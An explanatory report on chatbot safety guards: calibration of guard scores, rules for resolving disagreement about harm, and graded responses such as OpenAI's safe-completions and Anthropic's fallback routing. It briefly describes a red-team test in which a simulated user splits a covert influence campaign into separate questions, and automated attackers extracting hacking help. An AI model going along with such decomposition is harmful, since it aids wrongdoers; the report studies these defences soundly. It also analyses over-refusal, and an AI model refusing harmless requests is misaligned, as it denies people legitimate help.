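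ECE figures from different papers aren't comparable. For Qwen3Guard 0.6B on the OpenAI prompts, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5%, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which may explain part of the difference. A developer should therefore measure calibration with the settings, labels and kind of traffic the guard will have in use.

### When only the order of the scores is reliable

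Some commercial guards return a verdict without a score, and privacy rules may prevent a company from reading its users' messages to check the verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, October 2026) tested whether a separate model could estimate the chance that a guard's verdict is right. It used 13 datasets, each time training the separate model on 12 and testing it on the one left out.

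The estimates were poor as probabilities. The lowest average ECE for any pairing of a guard with a separate model was 20.6%. That pairing had an AUROC of 0.78, so a randomly chosen correct verdict would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time.

An imperfect ranking like this can still reduce errors. The three guards were wrong on about 33% to 44% of all items. Using the best separate model for each guard, Faulkner and colleagues could keep the 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts with the highest estimates at an error rate of 15%. They recommend choosing the cut-off by the error rate measured above it rather than by the estimate's face value. A cut-off of 0.85, for instance, wouldn't guarantee that 85% of the accepted verdicts are right.

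This approach still needs labelled examples to measure the error rate. If a new kind of attack appears, the old cut-off may let through many more mistakes, and a company that can't read the messages may not notice.

### How written reasoning can spoil a score

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This tends to make them more accurate, but it can make their scores much less useful for setting a strict threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without written reasoning, setting the threshold so that each wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe items. A version of Llama 3 8B trained as a guard caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

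An invented example shows how a more accurate guard can do so much worse. Each guard screens 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests scoring above 0.5 | 800 | 850 |
| Harmless requests scoring above 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| Harmful requests scoring above 0.9 | 400 | 850, all at 0.999 |
| Harmless requests scoring above 0.9 | 10 | 50, all at 0.999 |

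At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning guard is better in both respects. But a 1% limit on false positives allows only ten. The guard without reasoning can meet that limit with a threshold of 0.9 and still catch 400 harmful requests. The reasoning guard gives its 50 mistakes and 850 correct detections the same score, so any threshold blocks all of them or none. In practice, a reasoning guard's scores differ slightly, so it keeps some recall under the limit.

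The likely cause is the way developers read the score, which is the probability of the word "unsafe" after everything the model has already written. Once the model has concluded in its reasoning that a request is dangerous, hardly any other word can follow, so the score no longer reflects doubt about whether the reasoning was right. Chegini and colleagues tested this by stopping the reasoning after each word and reading the score. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average for other harmless messages that the guard wrongly flagged also approached certainty. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had selected cases that ended in an "unsafe" verdict, but the probability didn't have to end up so close to 100%.

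They also asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but word probabilities without reasoning gave the best results. Stated confidence probably did badly because the model used only a few different numbers, leaving too few possible thresholds. Averaging the scores from both modes gave high accuracy and good recall in a related task, detecting answers that their sources don't support. Chegini and colleagues don't report the same test for safety.

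*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an even more extreme pattern in a guard that screens text and images. When the guard wrote out its reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging verdicts over several runs would probably not help much, because a second run changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

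Na built ResponseGuard, which outputs a score without generating text. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% when it referred the half in which it was least confident. The referred half must have had an error rate of about 29%, so referral reduces the total number of mistakes only if the reviewer's error rate on those cases is lower.

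ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard are built on different language models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran the same models with and without reasoning. The gap in recall narrowed at false-positive rates of 3% and 5%, and reasoning did better when they allowed more false positives. An operator who considers a missed harm much worse than a wrong refusal might accept those rates, but one whose service gets millions of harmless requests a day might not.

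### Calibrated to whose judgment?

All these measurements treat the gold label as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this penalises a model for predicting disagreement accurately. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call each item in a set harmful, and a model predicts exactly that split. Its confidence is 0.6, but its verdict always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 and its ECE is 40%. To get an ECE of zero, the model would have to predict that all the raters agree.

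They propose three measures that compare a prediction with the raters' votes on the same item:

- **DistCE** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. It is zero only if the two match.
- **EntCE** is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more decisive than the raters.
- **RankCS** is the share of items for which the model puts the possible answers in the same order as the raters do.

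For an item that 60% of raters call harmful, three possible predictions compare as follows:

| Predicted share "harmful" | Gap from the majority label | DistCE | EntCE | Same order as the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | No |

The prediction of 0.9 looks best against the majority label and worst by DistCE. In the last row, the model's level of uncertainty is right but it gives the wrong answer the higher probability, so EntCE isn't enough by itself.

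Baan and colleagues tested the measures on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared a language model called RoBERTa with a perfect predictor that simply returned the raters' votes:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
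| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect predictor had the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but barely improved its match with the votes, because it improved the worst predictions but worsened some that had been almost exactly right. The dataset contains only pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on items with a clear answer.

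The paper's title is too strong if it means nobody should measure ECE on disputed items. A company may want to know how often its policy team would confirm a guard's verdict, and the team's rulings are the right labels for that, even if the public is divided. But a developer who trains a guard on soft labels should test it against the spread of votes.

The choice of labels can affect a guard's measured calibration more than any change a developer makes to the guard. The crowd's majority label differed from the Google experts' label in 34% of the DICES conversations. A guard that matched every expert label with complete confidence would therefore have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero against the experts' labels and 34% against the crowd's.

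### The errors that change a decision

ECE counts a gap of 0.2 equally wherever it occurs, but a wrong score matters only if it changes what the system does. Suppose a guard estimated the chance of misuse in the car-theft example, where the threshold for refusing is about 0.0099. If it gives 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7, the system refuses either way, so the gap of 0.2 does no harm. If it gives 0.005 when the true chance is 0.02, the gap is only 0.015, but the system answers at an expected loss of 2, when refusing would have had an expected loss of 0.98.

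The usual way of calculating ECE can't detect the second error. Liu and colleagues divided confidence into 15 equal bins, so every safe verdict with an unsafe score below about 0.067 falls into the top bin. That bin combines requests with a 0.1% chance of misuse and requests with a 5% chance, along with the most confident unsafe verdicts. A developer who uses a low threshold needs narrow bins around it and a lot of data. Measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 labelled requests with scores near the threshold.

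Repeated checks create another problem. ResponseGuard can score an answer after every sentence and stop it as soon as the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. This is probably partly because a long answer gives the guard many chances to make a mistake. A developer who checks every sentence should therefore choose the threshold based on the share of whole answers it interrupts.

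Severity matters as much as closeness to the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 test requests ask for help with a nerve agent and the guard confidently calls all 10 safe, those errors can raise the ECE by at most one percentage point. A guard could have an excellent ECE and still fail on every request that could lead to mass deaths. Lek and colleagues break their results down by dataset, and Pham and colleagues by format, but a dataset can contain both rude jokes and plans for murder. Benchmarks with graded labels, such as the five tiers of FlexBench, would let developers measure calibration separately for the most severe items.

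Such measurements need many severe examples, which are scarce. If a guard catches all of 300 test requests about nerve agents, a developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar requests. That limit doesn't apply to requests that attackers disguise in ways the test didn't include.

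## Whose judgment should decide when people disagree?

When people's judgments about harm conflict, a developer needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one decision about what a chatbot should do, even if a guard model predicts everyone's judgment perfectly. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite decisions from the same judgments.

### One set of votes, five rules

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about deaf people, and the developer knows how 100 raters would judge the chatbot's draft. Sixteen of the 20 deaf raters call the joke harmful, as do 24 of the 80 hearing raters. The deaf raters who object all rate the severity of the harm at 90 out of 100, the hearing raters who object rate it at 40, and everyone else rates it at 0. These numbers are invented.

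| Rule | Result of the count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40 of 100 object | Allow |
| Average severity, blocking at 25 or above | 24 | Allow |
| Deaf raters' votes count four times | 88 of 160 weighted votes object | Block |
| Veto for any group whose majority objects | 16 of 20 deaf raters object | Block |
| Each user's own standard | 60 accept the joke, 40 don't | Depends on who asks |

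Majority vote gives every rater the same power, and nobody has to decide who belongs to which group. It works well when people have similar stakes in the answer, such as whether a word counts as swearing. Here the stakes are unequal, and even if all 20 deaf raters objected, they would need 31 hearing raters to join them to win the vote. Such conflicts seem to be common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different demographic groups apply when they judge safety, and most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some items the majority had labelled safe.

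Averaging the severity ratings reflects how strongly people object. The deaf objectors are 16% of the raters but contribute 60% of the total severity. If the hearing objectors had also answered 90, the average would have been 36 and the system would have blocked the joke, although the vote would still have been 40 to 60. But the rule also rewards exaggeration. If the deaf objectors had answered 100 instead of 90, the average would have risen to 25.6, enough to block the joke. A developer can't tell whether those ten extra points reflect a worse injury, a different way of using the scale, or an attempt to get the joke blocked.

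### Giving the affected group more say

The system blocks the joke if a deaf rater's vote counts more than about 2.7 times as much as a hearing rater's. Counting each deaf rater's vote four times as much gives the two groups equal power overall, because there are four times as many hearing raters.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for listening especially to the people a text targets, because they suffer most of the harm and are likely to know more about it from experience. The researchers built a system that predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group would rate it. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters.

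The system named the targeted groups exactly in only 58 of 100 hand-checked comments. Such a mistake can change the decision. If the system gave the extra weight to 20 hearing raters, 30% of whom objected, as is usual for hearing raters, only 36% of the weighted votes would oppose the joke, and the system would allow it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments that need more human judgment.

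Giving extra weight to the judgment of the most affected group is easiest to defend when a text insults people who have little power. Landlords are the group most affected by an article about bad landlords, but few people would let them decide whether a chatbot may write it. Some texts also set groups against each other, for example by accusing one of hurting the other, and then the developer has to choose whose experience counts.

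### Juries that the deployer chooses

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever deploys a classifier choose whose judgment counts. The deployer assigns the seats on a 12-person jury, for instance by giving six to women or three to conservatives. A model predicts how each rater in its training data would judge a new comment. The system then randomly draws 100 juries of raters who fit the assigned seats, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median jury's result.

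In the joke example, a jury that mirrored the 100 raters would have two or three deaf members. If the deployer instead gave six seats to deaf raters and each jury decided by majority vote, about 52% of the possible juries would block the joke, 21% would allow it and 27% would tie. On average, fewer than half the jurors would object if four were deaf, but more than half would if five were, so changing one seat can reverse the decision. The system can search for the smallest change that does this, which shows the deployer how much the decision depends on the jury's make-up.

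Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to design juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. Compared with the raters behind a standard toxicity classifier, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries' decisions differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments on average. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for other comments.

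The 13.6% overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the model changed too. On comments with ten raters, the new model missed the raters' average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some decisions would therefore probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. Running the same model with both kinds of jury would separate the two effects.

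Jury learning shows who the judges are but doesn't ensure that they are chosen fairly. Gordon and colleagues warn that a deployer could fill a jury with racists, or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that people can challenge it.

### How much power should a veto give?

A group veto protects people who are too few to win a vote, and nobody has to decide how much weight their views get. But it becomes very restrictive as the number of groups grows. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless item, and the groups object independently, at least one will veto it 64% of the time. Small samples add mistakes. If only 40% of a group's members would object to an item, a random sample of 13 (the number of multiracial raters in DICES) would still contain a majority of objectors about 23% of the time.

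Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a veto that depends on how many people object and how much they dislike an answer compared with the alternatives. In the proportional version, a set of raters can block an answer if they all find it unacceptable and

number of objectors / number of raters > 1 − B

where B is the share of possible answers that all the objectors prefer to this one. If there are four possible answers and the objectors all rank this one last, B is ¾, so they need more than a quarter of the raters to block it.

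A second version divides the number of objectors by the number of people who find the answer acceptable, instead of by all raters. Suppose the joke is one of four possible answers, and only the 16 deaf objectors rank it last. The proportional veto allows the joke because 16/100 is less than ¼, but the second version blocks it because 16/60 is about 0.27, which is more than ¼. The second version also blocks anything that most people find unacceptable, since the objectors then outnumber everyone else. Neither version requires anyone to define demographic groups, because any set of people who share an objection can use the veto.

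Dong and colleagues compared the rules on 319 cases from CoVal, a dataset that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built from contested prompts. In each case, people ranked four answers and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 cases, majority vote allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. The proportional veto allowed an answer that fewer than half the raters accepted in 52 cases. The mixed version never allowed either kind of answer.

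Dong and colleagues had already proved that the mixed version can't fail either test, so its perfect result isn't evidence that it makes better decisions. According to the counts, the choice of rule matters in about one contested case in six. In 175 of the cases, at least one answer was acceptable to every rater, so a chatbot could often avoid the conflict by giving a different answer. The analysis assumes that people rank answers honestly, but a group could gain power by agreeing to rank one answer last.

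### Training a model on each rule

An aggregation rule can also affect a chatbot through its training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

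| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. That difference may partly reflect the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives about three labels per answer instead of one. Averaging also gives one label per answer, so comparing it with majority vote is fairer, and it still reduced toxicity 45% more. Even this comparison may put majority vote at a disadvantage, because three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, which leaves no majority. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the models trained only on unanimous ratings had very little training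 data.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, so the experiment is evidence that averaging can make a model less toxic by that measure. It doesn't settle whether the model is fairer to people who disagree.

### Letting each user decide

If an answer can harm only the person who reads it, the developer may not need one rule for everyone. One user may want a war story without graphic injuries while another wants every detail, and a chatbot can satisfy both. Predicting each user's standard is difficult, as the experiments with personal ratings showed, but users can state their preferences directly.

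A user's personal standard fails when someone else bears the harm. A user who asks for a joke about deaf people may want to send it to a deaf colleague, who never agreed to their standard. People who ask for such a joke are also more likely than others to think it harmless, so their own standards would rarely stop the requests that matter most to the colleague. Similarly, a car thief's personal standard would not protect car owners.

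A developer can let users set their own standards subject to a common minimum, so that they can make the chatbot stricter but can't remove protections for other people. Users may need some protection from their own settings too. Someone who allowed detailed discussion of self-harm for a research project might later read the answers during a crisis.

Setting the minimum still requires a rule for combining people's judgments. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats letting users choose, weighting everyone equally, seeking consensus and protecting the worst-off as different moral priorities, so choosing a rule is a moral decision.

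### Uncertainty about what is right

A developer may also be unsure whether the joke is wrong, which is a different problem from disagreement between people. Disagreement can be grounds for doubt, as *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues, but the share of people who object isn't the probability that they are right. If 40 of 100 raters object, a developer could still be 5% or 95% confident that the objectors are right, depending on their reasons. Even a developer with no doubts would have to ask whether she may impose her view on everyone else.

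Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. We estimate how strongly each moral theory favours each option, multiply each estimate by our confidence in the theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. Suppose a developer is 80% confident in a theory on which refusing to tell the joke loses 1 unit of value and telling it loses nothing. She is 20% confident in another theory, on which telling the joke wrongs deaf people and loses 10 units, while refusing loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for telling the joke and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for refusing, so under this rule she should refuse.

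This is the expected-harm calculation with moral theories in place of possible events, but its numbers are harder to obtain. If the second theory's loss were 3 units instead of 10, the expected loss from telling the joke would be only 0.6, and she should tell it. No observation could establish which figure is right, because the theories don't share a unit. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory that absolutely forbids eating pork and one that weighs gains and losses in welfare. Philosophers have no accepted method for comparing how wrong eating pork is under each theory.

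One response is to put every theory on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that a theory's influence should depend only on our confidence in it, not on the size of its numbers. If each theory's worst option counts as a loss of 1, telling the joke has an expected loss of 0.2 and refusing has 0.8, so the developer should tell it. This prevents "fanaticism", in which an improbable theory determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. But it also gives no extra weight to a theory on which the stakes really are higher.

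Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large party a reason to compromise with small ones. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with very little support can't win by luck.

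They illustrate the differences with a woman called Kira, who is choosing dinner:

| Theory | Kira's confidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most plausible, she eats the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no theory strongly objects to it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would plausibly lead to the curry as well.

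Majority votes in a parliament can also form a cycle. If three equally plausible theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Considering many decisions together allows more bargaining but makes the outcome very hard to work out. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as difficult as designing an ideal government.

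For a chatbot developer, the larger limitation is that the parliament represents only her own doubts. A view that millions of people hold gets no delegates if she is certain it's false. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, distinguish theories about what an uncertain individual should do from theories about how a society should handle reasonable disagreement. Under some theories of the second kind, the state may act only if it can justify the action to all reasonable people. That is close to giving every reasonable person a veto, so what the state may do depends heavily on who counts as reasonable.

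### Who should choose the rule?

Many people think a legitimate public body, rather than a company or its raters, should set the rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that without a moral theory that settles these disputes, whoever constrains an AI system's behaviour may gain illegitimate authority over other people. A public procedure can also give people who lose a decision a way to appeal and a chance to change the rule later. Both reasons apply even if the public body's moral judgment is no better than that of the company or its raters.

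Companies have taken smaller steps in this direction. In 2025, OpenAI asked members of the public to rank chatbot answers and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where a chatbot most needs a rule for resolving disagreement. Consulting the public also doesn't give it authority, since the company still decides whom to ask and what to change.

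A public body would face many of the same choices as a deployer who assigns seats on a jury. If its members voted as the raters did, a body drawn at random from the population would probably allow the joke, and one with half its seats reserved for deaf people would be more likely to block it. Somebody has to decide who sits on the body before it can vote, and a chatbot with users in many countries has no single public to draw from. The body would also need a voting rule. It could reasonably adopt different rules for different harms, such as expert judgment for poisonous gases, personal standards for gory fiction and extra weight for the targets of insults, but it would then have to decide which kind of harm a disputed request involves.

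Whoever chooses the rule can at least report whose judgment it overrides. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends stating what a safety limit excludes, who set it, and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. For the joke, a majority vote overrides 80% of the deaf raters and 30% of the hearing raters, while a group veto overrides 20% and 70%.

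## How do graded responses work in deployed systems?

When people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, a different answer may satisfy both sides. Deployed chatbots have several options between full help and refusal. They can leave out dangerous details, add a warning, ask what the user needs, pass the request to a weaker model or refer it to a person.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

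OpenAI trained its older models, such as o3, to refuse prompts that seemed malicious and answer the rest in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, shows how much the decision to refuse depended on wording. In one example, researchers asked o3 to work out the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away, and it gave full specifications. When they asked the same question more bluntly, o3 refused, but this protected nobody because anyone could get the details by rewording the question.

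OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which focuses on what an answer would help someone do rather than on what the user seems to intend. The model answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out instructions someone could carry out. If even partial help would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

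OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or fixing a fault in someone's plan. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves, and the model may give only a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when a user states it. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give to others.

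### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Training has two stages. In the first, a model reads each prompt together with OpenAI's policy on the subject, chooses one of the three kinds of response and writes an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The chatbot then trains on the remaining answers with the policy removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

In the second stage, the chatbot writes answers and receives a reward for each:

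r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline, minor violations fall in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to the car-theft question might compare as follows:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
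|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training favours the overview, and would favour the detailed answer only if the detailed answer's safety score were above two-thirds. But the detailed answer, which partly breaks the policy, still gets a higher reward than a refusal with alternatives. If no acceptable overview existed, this reward would push the model towards breaking the policy. The result therefore depends heavily on how generously the graders score a good refusal.

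Like the expected-harm approach, the reward compares several answers on a graded scale, but it doesn't multiply severity by the probability of misuse. In the three-action calculation, the best response changed from the overview to refusal once enough of the askers were thieves. The reward would not change with the share of thieves unless somebody changed the policy or the graders considered who was asking.

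The reward also can't go below zero, so a catastrophic answer and a useless refusal both get zero, whereas the expected-harm rule would count the catastrophe as far worse. Suppose the graders are equally likely to give a detailed answer with h = 0.9 a safety score of 1 or 0, and the model can't tell which. The answer's average reward is 0.45, which is still higher than the reward for the refusal with alternatives. A developer could deter the model from taking such risks by making the reward negative for severe violations.

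### What OpenAI's tests found

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so OpenAI also trained two smaller experimental models that differed only in safety training. It tested all four models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and collected four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

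In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose was unclear. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts overall, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The researchers think most of the additional failures there were less serious. GPT-5 gave more safe answers than o3 on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

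In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts but by more than a point on malicious ones. The scoring scale partly explains the difference. A bare refusal scores 1, a response with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. A model that learns to explain its refusals and suggest alternatives will therefore gain a point or two even if it withholds the same information.

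OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy:

| | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled results are good evidence that the method improves helpfulness without making answers less safe. Safety improved modestly, with the average rising from 2.51 to 2.57 on the reviewers' full scale from 0 to 3.

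Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could lead to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction. The main safety score can miss this kind of improvement because it labels every answer, even a borderline one, either "safe" or "unsafe". An answer that slightly oversteps the policy counts the same as instructions for making a weapon.

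Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison, since the prompts came from private conversations and OpenAI trained the experimental models itself. The graders judged only the text of the answers, and nobody tested whether one model's answers were more useful than another's to someone who wanted to do harm.

### What a partial answer still gives away

In reply to the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give any numbers and directed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets. It also offered to draw a circuit template with symbols in place of values, which the user could fill in from the data sheets. A professional under proper supervision could finish the job this way, but so could a patient wrongdoer. The partial answer slows the wrongdoer down and perhaps leads him to make mistakes, but how much protection that gives depends on his skill and determination.

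A user can also collect partial answers over a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier answers added up to. A model can do this only within the conversation it sees, so a user who spreads the questions over several accounts or chatbots may avoid being refused.

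Developers can find it hard to separate useful detail from dangerous detail, even on subjects they know well. Mythos 5 gave specific guidance to people who seemed certain to take illegal drugs anyway, on the reasoning that accurate information could reduce the harm. Anthropic then changed the standing instructions for Fable 5 in its own apps, so the model now declines to give doses, timing or drug combinations in advance but still provides information that could save a life in an emergency.

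### Warnings and clarifying questions

A warning leaves the information in an answer intact, so it can help an honest reader avoid an accident but doesn't stop someone who intends harm. In another test, a user asked Mythos 5 for the warning signs that an adult is grooming a child. The model identified the risk that an abuser could misuse the answer and added caveats, but it also gave examples of the language abusers use, in more detail than an earlier model had.

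Explanations may be more useful in refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that leaves a model's decision to refuse unchanged but steers the wording towards reasons and constructive alternatives. This helps honest users refused by mistake only if one of the alternatives meets their need.

A clarifying question could do more, since it may bring in information that the prompt lacks. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 sometimes gave more technical detail than needed at the start of a conversation, before the user's intent was clear. In one case, it answered an opening question by describing how forensic examiners deal with stamped serial numbers on weapons, which the question didn't call for. The information was easy to find elsewhere, but a short answer followed by a question would have let the model learn more before going further.

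People can lie about their reasons for asking. Suppose the chatbot asks everyone who poses the car-theft question why they want to know, and two of the five thieves in every 1,000 askers give themselves away. Refusing those two leaves three thieves among 998 askers, or about 0.3%, which is just low enough to justify a detailed answer under the earlier calculation. The expected loss falls from about 0.35 per asker to 0.30, though it wouldn't fall at all if all five thieves lied. But if having to explain themselves bothers honest askers more than about a twentieth as much as a wrong refusal would, the chatbot should skip the question and give everyone the overview.

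Clarifying questions are not among OpenAI's three kinds of response, and there is little evidence on how well they work for risky requests. They are probably most useful when a prompt has several innocent meanings or when an honest answer would change what help is appropriate. For example, the answer might show whether a question about an overdose concerns an emergency.

### Passing requests to a weaker model

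On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about certain subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The subjects at launch were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A separate safeguard covered work on building advanced AI models.

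Fable 5's cybersecurity screening has two stages. A simple detector reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) on every request. If the detector finds something suspicious, it sends the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks on known flaws in a browser engine, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps.

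Routing flagged requests to a weaker model limits the extra ability a wrongdoer can get from the stronger one, but the weaker model's answer may still be harmful. When Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get each model to complete short hacking tasks, the attacker succeeded on 5% of them with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Many of the tasks were simple, and anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so the fallback adds little risk.

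The response is graded, but the decision to reroute a request still depends on a threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A fallback makes a wide margin easier to defend. In the car-theft example, a wrong refusal counted as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 100, which put the threshold at about 1%. If an honest user loses only 0.1 by getting a weaker model's answer, and that answer gives a wrongdoer no additional help, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The loss may be smaller still for someone asking a school biology question, but for a drug designer who needs the stronger model, it could be nearly as large as the loss from a refusal. Developers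 who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API must set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, flagged requests fail.

Anthropic later divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, until it can confirm who is asking. It allows many low-risk dual uses but blocks a large share of them as part of the safety margin. Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should get through. In effect, Anthropic roughly weighs harms against benefits for whole categories of task, without using numbers.

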